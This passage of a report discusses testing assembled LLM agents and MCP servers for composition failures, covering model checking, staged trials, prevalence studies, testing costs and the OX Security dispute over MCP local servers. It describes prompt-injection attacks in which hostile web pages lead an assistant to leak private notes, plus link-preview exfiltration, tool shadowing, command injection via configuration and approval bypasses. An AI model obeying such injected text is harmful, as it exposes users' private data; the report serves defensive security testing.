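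The framework also combines only two protocols or systems at a time. Zheng and colleagues chose this limit because adding a third would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. Testing MCP servers in pairs would have a similar weakness. Suppose one server supplies headlines from a fixed news feed, another reads private files, and a third can only send email. The news and file servers have no way to send data out, the news and email servers have no private data, and the file and email servers receive no untrusted text. Every pair would pass a test for data theft, but the three together meet Willison's full condition.

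Only two of the eight combined models have implementation tests. For the other six, the counterexamples show what the specifications permit, but real software may add safeguards that the specifications don't require. In one single-protocol test, for instance, MCP's HTTP connection made up for a weakness in the protocol's session rules.

The study used the MCP specification of 25 November 2025, and the July 2026 revision removed some of the features the study checked. In one counterexample, a client closes an MCP session but its credential still works. The current protocol has no such session, so the sequence no longer applies in that form, but a credential can still remain valid after the task that needed it ends. AgentThread links each rule to its source text, which should make it easier to update. Researchers would still have to collect the new documents, check the new records and revise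 the adapters.

Zheng and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of prevalence, because they chose the protocols and obligations themselves and didn't sample deployed systems.

### Live trials in stages

Of these methods, only running the assembled system shows what a particular model does. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend staged tests that gradually increase the system's exposure to possible harm. Their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which supported the work, notes that traditional tests of single agents don't capture the risks the report describes.

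Testers could first try the three-agent assistant with simulated supplier pages, invented notes and an email tool that sends nothing. They could then connect the real servers inside an isolated environment and direct all email to a test inbox. Next, a few employees could use the assistant with harmless data and approve each email. The testers would move to the next stage only if the results met a limit they had set beforehand.

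Reid and colleagues recommend comparing evidence from simulations, operating records, suitable baselines and red teaming, in which people search for weaknesses. Their central concern is validity, including whether a test measures what it is meant to measure and whether its results match what happens in use. For example, a simulation in which every supplier page has the same layout could give a very misleading estimate of how often the researcher misreads a price.

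The report covers six kinds of failure, including errors that spread between agents and blind spots that agents share because they use similar models. It excludes adversarial settings, so a hostile supplier page would need a separate test. It also covers only the measurement of risk and sets no pass mark, leaving each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

In a follow-up report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend deliberately introducing faults where components meet, such as corrupted results, delays, contradictory tool outputs and missing agents. Testers then record whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. In the price comparison, they could change "per hundred units" to "per unit" in the researcher's report and see whether either of the other agents noticed before the email went out.

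The 2026 report also recommends testing the people who approve an agent's actions. Testers can mix known bad requests in with ordinary ones and measure how many the reviewers catch under a normal workload. This would complement Agentproof's check, since a graph can show that a reviewer is on the route but not whether the reviewer will notice a problem.

Live trials cover only a sample of what a system can do. Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that two runs from the same starting point can end differently. Testers therefore have to repeat trials to get usable statistics, and the cost can become prohibitive. They may also struggle to decide what counts as part of the system, because agents and their connections may change during use. Researchers mostly test simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between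 what they evaluate and what happens after deployment.

Judging whether a test passed can introduce errors too. Testers often use another language model as the judge, and if it resembles the agents being tested, it may make the same mistakes. For the two-server assistant, a log of outgoing requests is much better evidence of what was sent than a judge's opinion, but it can't show whether a recommendation to cancel an order was reasonable.

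### Which faults each method can find

A developer who uses only one of these methods will miss some kinds of fault. The table compares the methods on five examples from this and earlier sections.

| Fault | Graph check | Model checking | Live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut around human review | Finds it if the graph is accurate | Finds it if the description includes the workflow | Finds it if a run takes the shortcut |
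| A web page that leads the assistant to send out the notes | Shows only that the calls can happen in that order | Finds the sequence | Shows how often the tested attacks succeed |
| An exit that nobody listed, such as Slack's link previews | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if testers monitor the receiving address |
| A misread unit that later agents accept | Misses it | Misses it unless the description includes such errors | Finds it if testers check the figures |
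| A server that changes after the test | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The results of one method can also improve another. A model checker can produce a short list of harmful sequences, which testers can then try to trigger with the real model. AgentThread's own replays instead make the calls in a fixed order, so they show that the software permits a sequence but not how often a model would choose it. Likewise, if a live trial reveals that Slack requests linked pages, the developer can add that exit to the description and search again.

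No test before deployment can catch the last fault in the table. Once the operator of a remote server changes its code, the earlier test result no longer describes the system in use.

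## Is such testing rare, and if so why?

Such testing is probably rare, though the evidence is indirect because no survey seems to have asked deployers whether they test assembled agents for composition failures. Open-source agent projects often test their ordinary code but seldom test it with hostile text, and few companies publish safety results for a complete agent. The number of possible combinations only partly explains this, because most projects don't appear to have even one test with hostile text.

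### What open-source projects test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars, and sorted the tests they found into four overlapping groups.

| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 (87.3%) | OpenHands cleans up old sandboxes correctly |
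| Security and safety tests | 95 (60.5%) | Browser Use blocks a prohibited web domain |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team scenarios | 78 (49.7%) | The model in Gemini CLI chooses the expected sequence of tools |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak and similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) | oh-my-claudecode rejects file paths that contain hidden line breaks |

The last group is the closest, though imperfect, match to a compositional test with an adversary. The oh-my-claudecode example checks the code that assembles a prompt and apparently doesn't involve a model. Some of the 78 projects with evaluations may also run the whole agent against an attack but label the test as something else. The true share could be somewhat below or well above 5%.

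Dai and colleagues also looked for routes by which untrusted text could influence a later tool call or disclosure, and recorded such routes in 45 projects. Of the projects with this problem, 97.8% had no prompt injection or adversarial test. If both figures refer to the same projects, only one of the 45 had such a test. The true number of affected projects is probably higher, since 119 of the projects studied can control a browser and nearly all can send data over a network.

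A company that deploys one of these agents may run private tests that don't appear in the repository, and the sample leans towards coding and browser agents. The reviewers also used a language model to help find relevant files and didn't measure how often they agreed with one another. But even a thorough set of tests in a repository would leave out what users add themselves, and in 127 of the projects they can add MCP servers, plugins or similar extensions that give the agent new powers.

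An agent's tests may also miss the code that matters most here, which is code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a requested tool call and decides what to run. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied this code in ten large agents. The projects' own tests ran 44% of its lines on average, from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code. When the researchers planted small faults in this code, the tests caught only 34% on average. Code that checks a tool's permissions generally had better coverage than code that coordinates agents, where the possible inputs are much harder to list.

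These tests check whether software works, not whether it withstands an attack, but they do suggest that developers tend to undertest the connections between the model and everything else. Xiong and colleagues built a program that generates tests for this code and found 122 bugs with it, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted.

### What companies report

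Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described systems in production or in a pilot. Asked about evaluation, with the option to choose several methods, 74% of respondents said that people check the agent's output, 52% that they use a language model as a judge, and 42% that they use fixed rules.

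Only 31 people answered that question, and they weren't a random sample, because the researchers recruited mainly through their own networks and events. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share who rely on people could be from about 57% to 86%.

Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected results). They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system in use. These methods mostly need real users, so much of the checking happens after release.

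None of this measures compositional safety testing directly. A person who checks an agent's output might not look at its tool calls. But the interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness ahead of security, and relied for security mainly on design choices such as read-only access. 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

Companies that sell agents publish even less documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks. Twenty of the 30 support MCP and six support A2A, so many of them can work with tools or agents that their developers have never seen.

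The Index covers only what companies make public, so it can miss tests they run but don't publish. HubSpot, for example, hired an outside firm to try to break into its Breeze agents but didn't publish the method or the results. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The Index is therefore good evidence that customers can't see such tests, but weaker evidence that companies don't run them.

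At least one large company, Amazon, checks combinations. Its internal registry, described earlier, scans agent configurations for dangerous sets of capabilities. The scan doesn't run the agent, but it shows that the idea of checking combinations is known and practical.

### Why a system card doesn't cover the customer's agent

A system card is a developer's report of the safety tests it ran before a release. Most cards describe a model, and only four of the 30 agents in the Index had a card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

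The system card for ChatGPT Agent covers jailbreaks, hallucinations, cyber capabilities and autonomy, among other subjects. OpenAI makes both the model and the software around it, so it can test the two together. Most companies that sell agents can't do the same, because they build on another company's model.

Even OpenAI can't test the servers that a customer connects later. Staufer and colleagues point out that an agent's evaluation results depend on its available tools and how much autonomy it has. The model's developer knows neither for a customer's system. The model's card can include how often the model follows injected instructions, but not whether the host in the two-server assistant asks for approval before the notes in `suppliers.txt` are sent out.

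Developers have released many models since the Index closed, and the newer cards may include more tests with tools connected. A developer could, for instance, test its model with a few hundred popular MCP servers. Such tests would help customers who use those servers in their usual settings, but not customers who rely on internal servers.

### What testing every combination would cost

Suppose a company lets its staff choose from ten MCP servers. Testing every pair and every group of three means testing 165 combinations:

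```text
pairs:    10 × 9 / 2      =  45
triples:  10 × 9 × 8 / 6  = 120
total                     = 165
```

One successful run does little to rule out a failure that happens once in a hundred runs. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 4.9%. So if 300 runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Testing all 165 combinations this way takes 49,500 runs.

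That figure is too low in one respect, because the 95% applies to each combination separately. If all 165 failed 1% of the time, about eight would still pass. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the company would need about 807 runs for each, or 133,000 altogether.

In another respect, the figure is too high. If every employee always has all ten servers connected, there is only one combination to test, and 300 runs are enough to bound its failure rate for a given mix of tasks. But if each task uses one of the 45 pairs of servers at random, each pair gets about seven runs, and seven successes only show that the pair's failure rate is probably below 35%.

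The computing time may be manageable. At two minutes per run (an assumption, since agent tasks vary widely in length), 49,500 runs take 1,650 hours, or less than a day on 100 machines. Judging the results is a bigger obstacle. At one minute per run, a person would need 825 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. Software can find a planted string in outgoing requests, but it often can't judge a business recommendation, and most respondents to the survey by Pan and colleagues relied on people to decide whether an output was right.

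Then a server changes. It belongs to nine pairs and 36 triples, so its update reopens 45 combinations, or 13,500 runs.

Testers can cut these numbers a lot by starting with the combinations that could leak data. Suppose the ten servers are:

- the web-fetching server, which brings in untrusted text and can also send data out
- a news server, which only brings in untrusted text
- three servers that hold private data
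- a server that can only send email
- four servers that do none of these things, such as a calculator

The web-fetching server and any one of the three private stores together meet Willison's three-part condition, which makes three risky pairs. The news server, the email server and any one of the private stores also meet it together, which adds three triples. These six are the only combinations that meet the condition but would no longer meet it if any one server were removed.

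| What the company tests | Combinations | Runs at first | Runs after the web-fetching server changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair and triple | 165 | 49,500 | 13,500 |
| Every pair and triple that meets the condition | 27 | 8,100 | 7,200 |
| Only the smallest sets that meet it | 6 | 1,800 | 900 |

Testing only the six smallest sets takes less than 4% of the original runs. But this shortcut works only if the company has sorted the servers correctly. It would miss an exit that nobody listed, such as Slack's link previews. It would also miss tool shadowing by the calculator and any harm other than data theft. Testing all 27 combinations catches some of the shadowing, because it includes triples that add a harmless-looking server to a risky pair.

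Researchers have begun to study which tests to keep. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) describes a method that lists sequences of tool calls with unsafe outcomes and measures how many of them a set of tests covers. Its scenarios involve users with harmless or ambiguous requests, so it could help with composition failures that occur without an attacker. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks without running the agent first, on ten benchmarks. When 20% of the tasks were used to estimate the agent's overall success rate, a method adapted from conventional software testing had the lowest median error on five of the benchmarks. No method was best at both estimating the success rate and exposing failures early. A company therefore has to decide which of these it wants more, and for safety, finding failures early is usually more useful.

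Frameworks and models, like servers, add to the number of combinations. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) reports that 96% of the top-starred agent projects it examined use more than one framework. If a company offers its staff a choice of two models, every number in the table doubles.

Time and money are still a poor explanation for why only eight of the 157 projects had such a test. Dai and colleagues counted any test of this kind, however small. A developer can write one hostile web page, plant one string in a file and run the agent 20 times in an afternoon. Twenty runs would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but they would catch an attack that works most of the time, as many of those in earlier sections did.

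### Random trials against an attacker who adapts

The calculation above assumes that the test runs resemble the runs that matter. This is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, such as a misread unit, if the tester uses realistic tasks. It fails for attacks, because attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

Suppose that one in 10,000 wordings of a hostile web page reliably makes the assistant leak the notes. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has about a 3% chance of including one that works, so the test will almost certainly show no failures. An attacker needs to find only one such wording and can then reuse it against everyone who runs the same system.

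Running a single wording 300 times doesn't solve the problem either. Shaikh and Montaruli's repeated test showed that the outcome seldom changes, so 300 repeats of one attack provide much less information than the formula assumes.

Attackers can also automate the search. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews methods in which a language model rewrites an attack after each failure or explores a tree of variations. Testers can use the same methods, and tools already exist. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, which runs an agent with tools in a sandbox, and Microsoft's PyRIT, which runs attacks over several turns and can score the agent's tool calls instead of its text. Scoring the calls matters because an agent can give a polite, correct answer while leaking data through a call.

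If 1,000 guided attempts in an adaptive test fail, the tester knows that the system withstood that method with that budget, but can't infer how often the system would fail against other attackers. The result is still much better evidence about an attack than 300 random runs.

### Variable models and changing parts

A conventional test gives a program an input and compares the output with the right answer. An agent may take different steps to reach the same answer each time, so a fixed comparison produces false alarms.

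*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a partial answer. Testers replace the model with prepared replies, so every run is the same, then record what the agent does and check the record automatically. For the two-server assistant, the prepared replies could request the harmful calls directly, first to read the notes and then to fetch an address that contains them. The test passes if the host blocks the last call. Testers need one run for each path instead of 300 because they assume that the attacker has already steered the model.

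This method can check a host's safeguards with few resources, but like AgentThread's replays, it can't show how often a real model would make those requests. It also isn't useful for a host without safeguards, which would fail the test every time. So far, the evidence for the method is qualitative and comes from case studies.

Changes to the components add to this variation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may pass an attack test at release and fail it after a model upgrade, and recommends turning every successful attack into an automated test that each later version must pass. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues found upgrades so disruptive that they kept old models running beside new ones. Zheng and colleagues note that a one-time audit also goes out of date as protocol specifications, SDKs and the code that joins protocols are revised.

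In the example with ten servers, suppose each server changes once a month. Retesting after every change would take 135,000 runs a month. The company could instead hold the updates back and install them together, which would require only one full retest of 49,500 runs. But this would delay security fixes, and the company can't hold back changes to a remote server that someone else operates.

It can at least detect some changes by checking hashes of tool definitions, as Invariant Labs recommended. The practitioner's account in InfoQ says people should review only significant changes, because reviewers who get too many alerts start to approve them without reading. It also recommends monitoring what each server normally connects to, and estimates that learning what is normal takes two to three weeks of traffic. If a server's behaviour changes with every fortnightly update, there may never be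 enough time to learn this.

These costs probably explain why teams that test once don't test again, but they don't explain why a team would never test at all.

### Missing test environments

A team needs somewhere safe to test an agent that may send emails or delete records, and building one can take longer than building the agent. Two of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data because no public data existed for their fields. Another team gave each client its own set of tools, so a test written for one client was of little use for the next. Supabase acknowledges that many of its users have no separate test database.

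Feedback can also arrive too late. An agent that prepares insurance paperwork gets real feedback only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Only coding agents usually get quick feedback, from compilers and automated tests.

For common business services, the obstacle is getting smaller. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests agents on mock versions of nine families of online services, so an attack changes only invented data. Its code is public, so a team could in principle adapt it. However, a mock service reproduces only the behavior its author thought to copy. Testing on a mock Slack without link previews, for example, would have missed the leak described earlier.

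Another option is shadow mode, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends as a late stage of testing. The agent works on real inputs instead of simulated ones, but the test environment blocks any action with an outside effect, and the team studies the recorded steps. Shadow mode needs care with `fetch`. If the environment blocks file changes and emails but lets the assistant request any web address, instructions on a hostile page could lead it to send out the real notes during the test.

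### Do limits on autonomy make such tests unnecessary?

Many teams would say they already manage this risk by limiting the harm their agents can do. Findings from Pan and colleagues give this claim considerable support. Sixteen of the 20 teams they interviewed use workflows with a fixed structure. Of the systems they surveyed, 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. One team's agent can only write bug reports for engineers to read. Other teams check an agent's changes in a sandbox before applying them to a live system.

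If the developer fixes the order of the tools and a person sends every email, most of the 165 combinations can't arise, so running 49,500 tests would waste money. A person who knows the business may also catch an error that no automated test would detect, such as a recommendation to drop a good supplier.

A limit on the number of steps doesn't stop a short attack. Snyk demonstrated one that took three tool calls, so even a five-step limit would have allowed it. A person who read only the final reply would have seen nothing unusual.

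Several of the other limits have the same kind of gap. Giving the agent only the user's permissions didn't stop the leak of social security numbers, because the attack took effect when a user with the right permissions used the agent. Just over half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own employees, which means fewer hostile users but not fewer hostile web pages. According to Pan and colleagues, the teams chose these limits largely to make their agents reliable, and security was a side benefit.

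Approval steps may not apply everywhere either. Dai and colleagues found approval or authorisation controls in most projects, but in 123 of the 157 projects they also recorded a possible way around a check. An action that needs confirmation in the interactive version might run without it in an automatic mode or through another interface. They present these possible bypasses as places to review, not as confirmed flaws.

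Limits are also far from universal. In the Index, two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene once a task had started. Six of the business platforms could run agents without any person involved, in response to an event such as a new email, which a stranger could have written.

### Priorities and ownership

There is only weak evidence for commercial pressure, the explanation people give first. The InfoQ article says that companies are putting MCP into production faster than its security specification is maturing. It also gives a first-hand account of a team that found its testing harness open to the internal network without a login and needed only 20 minutes to shut it down. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits the idea that some gaps persist because nobody has looked for them, even when they are quick to fix.

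In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents with deployed agents wanted higher productivity, and 12% wanted to reduce risk. When respondents ranked their development challenges, 38% put technical performance first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Teams still struggling to make an agent work reliably have an understandable reason to postpone testing it against attacks. None of these studies describes a team that planned a compositional test and dropped it to meet a deadline, so the link to commercial pressure remains a guess.

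There is better evidence that nobody is clearly responsible for this testing. AgentThread's analysis found that no protocol assigns responsibility for the software that joins two protocols. Responsibility is also unclear on business platforms. A customer who builds an agent on HubSpot's platform can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, and HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which the customer will use the agent. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who see only documentation about the model may conclude that someone has tested the whole agent.

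Testers who find a composition failure may still struggle to get their report accepted. Zheng and colleagues note that security teams expect a report to contain a reproducible attack, a clear harm and a specific repair. A composition failure involves several steps across several companies' software, and the company that receives the report can see each step as intended behaviour. In one dispute over MCP's local connections, the upstream developers considered the reported behaviour part of the design, but products built on MCP still needed protection once concrete attacks appeared.

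## Who is responsible for the safety of the combination?

Nobody has a clear duty to test an assembled agent for composition failures. The job falls by default to the organisation that assembles the agent, because usually only that organisation knows which parts are connected. But the organisation relies on several others for information about those parts, and each of them can argue that its own part worked as documented. Anthropic and the security company OX Security had this kind of dispute in April 2026 over how MCP starts local servers.

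### What each party controls and can see

| Party | Controls | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol maintainers | Rules for messages and logins | Proposals and reported flaws | How a given company uses MCP |
| SDK authors | Shared code and its default settings | Bug reports | Where an application got the values it passes to the SDK |
| Server authors | Tools, descriptions and permission checks | Calls to their own server | The user's request and the other servers |
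| Framework makers | How text moves between steps and agents | Their own code and examples | The tools and prompts developers add |
| Model developers | Training and the model's own safeguards | Their test results and, if they host the model, the text it receives | Approval settings and what the tools can reach |
| Assembling organisation | Choice of parts, credentials and approval settings | The whole configuration, and logs if it keeps them | The model's training and the code of remote servers |

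One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude, makes hosts and employs MCP's two lead maintainers. The organisation that assembles the components may be one person with no security team who has installed two servers in Claude Desktop.

Parties can also wrongly assume that someone else's safeguard will work. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) that server developers may write overly permissive tools because they expect the model to use them safely. The customer can later switch to a weaker model, and the server's developer would have no way of knowing.

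### The dispute over local servers

A host has to start a server on the user's own machine before it can use it. The SDK does this by running a command, with its arguments, from the host's configuration as a new process. The host and server then exchange messages through standard input and output (STDIO), as the assistant's file-reading server does.

The SDK can't check whether the command will start an MCP server before running it. If the command starts another program instead, the connection fails, but that program has already run. This does no harm if a trusted person wrote the command, but a stranger who can supply it can run programs on the machine.

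OX Security found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add their own STDIO server by entering a command. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, then traced the behaviour to the official SDK. LangChain and Anthropic both told them the behaviour was expected.

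OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw at the core of MCP. OX ran commands on six live platforms and got a malicious test entry into nine of 11 MCP registries. These direct findings are much stronger evidence than the figures in the title, because a download doesn't show that an outsider can change anyone's configuration. In its own advice to developers, OX locates the danger in user input that reaches the configuration. The two-server assistant contains the same SDK code, but if its configuration is fixed and no tool can edit it, a web page can't attack it this way.

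OX lists ten affected products, nine of them with a severity of critical. Three had a patch at the time:

- In LiteLLM, a logged-in user could supply a command through a configuration in JSON, a common data format.
- In Bisheng, the route was the user interface, and anyone could register an account.
- In DocsGPT, an attacker who intercepted a connection could change its transport type.

OX marks six others only as "reported" and one, Upsonic, as "warning". Bisheng and Jaaz have the same vulnerability number in the list, so one of those entries is probably wrong. Each patch protects users of one product but doesn't change the SDK's behaviour.

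Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". That answer fits a code editor, where injected text might lead the agent to edit the configuration file and the user can refuse, but not a web form where the attacker enters the command. Even in an editor, it holds only if the editor asks for permission, and OX reports that its attack on the Windsurf editor needed no user interaction.

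A better argument for Anthropic's position is that code for starting programs has to start whatever it receives, and the SDK has no way to determine whether a command came from the developer or from a stranger's web form. The application has that information, so it is the right place for the check. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. Checking the command more strictly wouldn't protect a user who chooses a malicious server.

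OX's best argument is about prevention at scale. Several products made the same mistake independently, so more developers will probably make it too, and a change in the SDK would reach all of them at once. The company points out that most developers aren't security engineers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists the four changes OX proposed:

1. Replace free-form commands with entries from a manifest, a fixed list of what may run.
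2. Block high-risk programs by default.
3. Require developers to set a "dangerous mode" flag before a command can contain values that change at run time.
4. Have marketplaces require a security manifest signed by a verified developer.

OX's own findings are a reason not to rely on the second proposal. Upsonic already had a list of permitted commands, but an attacker could get around it through the arguments of `npx` and `npm`, two permitted programs that can download and run other code. The third proposal is more convincing because the SDK wouldn't have to determine whether a command is safe. A legitimate developer would need to add one line of code, and anyone reviewing the application could see the risk. A developer could still set the flag without thinking, so the proposal wouldn't have prevented every case on the list.

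Anthropic was right that starting a command is necessary, but this doesn't justify leaving the risky case without a warning. According to ITPro, Anthropic later updated its security policy, advising caution with STDIO and stating that developers are responsible for securing their code.

Under the MCP project's policy, whoever receives a report of a flaw in one official SDK checks whether the others share it, and the maintainers then try to release their fixes together. The policy describes no similar process for a failure that involves a host, a model and two independent servers. It covers flaws in the specification and official SDKs, so someone reporting the attack on the two-server assistant would first have to show that one of these was at fault.

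### What the current specification requires

The specification has strict rules for credentials but leaves most decisions about the combination to the host.

| Subject | Required | Recommended | Left to the host or operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| User consent | No approval for each call | A person can refuse a call and see its inputs first | Which calls need approval and whether users can turn it off |
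| Tool results | Servers sanitise their output | Clients validate results before the model reads them | Whether text from one server may influence calls to another |
| Remote authorization | If implemented, a valid token on every request | HTTP implementations follow the authorization rules | Whether to require a login at all |
| Local servers | No login | The server takes credentials from its environment | Isolating the server from the rest of the machine |

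A remote server with no login can still comply with MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) labels authorization "OPTIONAL", and OAuth 2.1 is mandatory only for those who choose to implement the authorization rules. News coverage has made this less clear. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 revision mandates OAuth 2.1.

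The authorization rules are demanding for those who do implement them, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) includes the token checks described earlier. These checks establish who may call a server, but not whether the user or a web page prompted the call. In the attack on the two-server assistant, `fetch` would still send out the notes even if it required a valid token.

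### How the authorization rules tightened

The original 2024 version of MCP had no authorization rules. Each later revision tied tokens more closely to a particular server or purpose.

| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Required clients to name the server a token is for, and replaced default login addresses with published metadata |
| November 2025 | Added native support for defining scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read` |
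| July 2026 | Added checks on who issued a login response, tied client credentials to their issuer, and clarified how clients request more permissions |

The July 2026 issuer check addresses a failure that arises only when a client uses several authorization servers, the services that log users in and issue tokens. An attacker who runs one of these servers can trick the client into believing that a login code from an honest server came from the attacker's server. The client then sends the code to the attacker, who can try to exchange it for a token. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* points out that the attacker doesn't have to break any cryptography.

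Under the new rule, the client records the expected issuer's name before it opens the login page, then compares it with the name in the response. The client must stop if the names differ, or if the name is missing and the authorization server has announced that it always includes it. If the server has made no such announcement and sends no name, the client continues without the check, which leaves a gap for older authorization servers. The maintainers expect a later revision to require all authorization servers to send the name.

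The protocol's maintainers could fix this composition failure, because the client can compare two names without interpreting anyone's intent. A rule against acting on hostile text is much harder to write, because the host would have to identify which text caused the model's next call.

Tabata (2026) describes six refinements in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* and stresses that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. Agents that work for hours across many services and ask for more permissions as they go are less familiar.

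For example, an agent might start with permission to read documents on a remote server. When it later tries to save one, the server replies that the call needs `files:write`. The client should then request a token with both the old permissions and the new one, so that the agent keeps the access it still needs. Each request adds only what the next step requires, but the agent's permissions can grow over a long task because the old ones carry over. A web page it reads in the third hour could therefore lead it to do more damage than the same page in the first hour. A developer could limit this by ending the authorization after each task, though the user would have to log in more often.

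### Does the stateless revision move security duties to developers?

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed protocol sessions. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026), a September article in VentureBeat, argues that this moves security enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. The argument is partly right, but Nik Kale, who builds agent systems that use MCP, bases it on his reading of the specification and does not measure attacks.

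His strongest example is the handle, an identifier such as a shopping server's basket number, which now replaces session state. The old session ID travelled in an HTTP header, which the model had no need to read. The handle is in the model's context, so injected text could lead the model to reveal it or replace it with another.

If the server checks that the caller owns the basket, a stolen handle is useless to a thief with a different account. If it accepts any caller who has the handle, the handle works as a password. Kale's headline describes this second case, and the specification advises servers that require authentication to avoid it. The ownership check doesn't help when hostile text steers the user's own agent, because that agent has both the right handle and the right token.

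The old sessions provided less protection than "moving enforcement" suggests. MCP's 2025 security guidance already advised against using sessions for authentication. Akamai, which sells security and network services, notes that attackers who obtained a session ID could impersonate its user, and that the revision eliminates this attack. But developers now have to secure any state they still need.

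The other risks in the debate have different causes. Kale warns about MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server send interactive web pages for the host to display. An attacker who stores a script in such a page could get it to run when another user opens it. The host displays the page in a sandbox, which limits the damage, but hosts that support the extension still face a new risk, with or without sessions.

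Akamai's report, as SC Media summarises it, also warns that attackers could gain privileges by injecting values into the new `_meta` block. Because the client fills in this block, it doesn't prove that the client has permission. A developer who used to read a client's details once per session could easily write a server that treats the block as proof.

How much the revision changes depends mostly on what a server does. The Agentic AI Foundation expected most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, and those that rely on sessions or long-running work to need a broader review. Neither server in the two-server assistant stores anything between calls, so the revision hardly affects their security. It doesn't change who is responsible for combining them either, because earlier versions also left the context to the host.

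### What outside guidance asks for

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper says it covers "almost forty" threats in 12 categories, although it lists 34. It says that hostile text in retrieved data becomes a bigger risk when servers call other servers. Its controls, such as signed code, sandboxes, narrow tools and an inventory of approved servers, mostly apply to individual components. The chapter on controls mentions testing only once, for updates. An organisation could follow that advice, approve the web-fetching server and the file-reading server separately, and never test them together.

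Some of the coalition's advice does address the whole system. It recommends recording which tools the agent chose, the parameters it used and the prompt it was responding to. Such a log would connect the three calls in Snyk's attack. The paper recommends this logging in hosts, clients and servers, but a server doesn't receive the user's prompt, so in practice the host has to record it. The coalition also advises companies that can't accept the risk of a dangerous call to keep confirmation prompts on and prevent ordinary users from disabling them. It recognises that people who see too many confirmation prompts approve them without thinking, so it doesn't want safety to depend on approval alone.

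OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The list includes insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, both of which concern the assembled system. OWASP also has a separate draft list for MCP, which includes tool poisoning and sharing too much context. These lists help a tester choose what to look for, but they don't set criteria for passing. A team that applies them to one server at a time will miss the same failures that other component tests miss.

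The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to asking for a compositional test. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends measuring a system under conditions similar to those it will run in. For the two-server assistant, that would mean testing with both servers connected and the real approval settings. But the framework is voluntary and predates MCP, so it has no instructions for choosing which combinations to test. In early 2026 NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, whose early work covers security and agent identity. Better identity standards would help show which agent made a call, but the agents in the handoff attacks all had legitimate identities.

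### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, so it doesn't require every deployer to test a combination. High-risk systems would normally include an agent that screens job applicants but not an assistant that compares suppliers' prices. The duties for listed uses such as hiring now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

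For high-risk systems, the Act makes the provider responsible for testing. Article 9 requires testing before the system goes into use, against measures and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires the system to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with other systems and to outsiders' attempts to manipulate it. The Act doesn't use the term "compositional testing", but a provider would probably have to test an agent's model and tools together to show this resilience.

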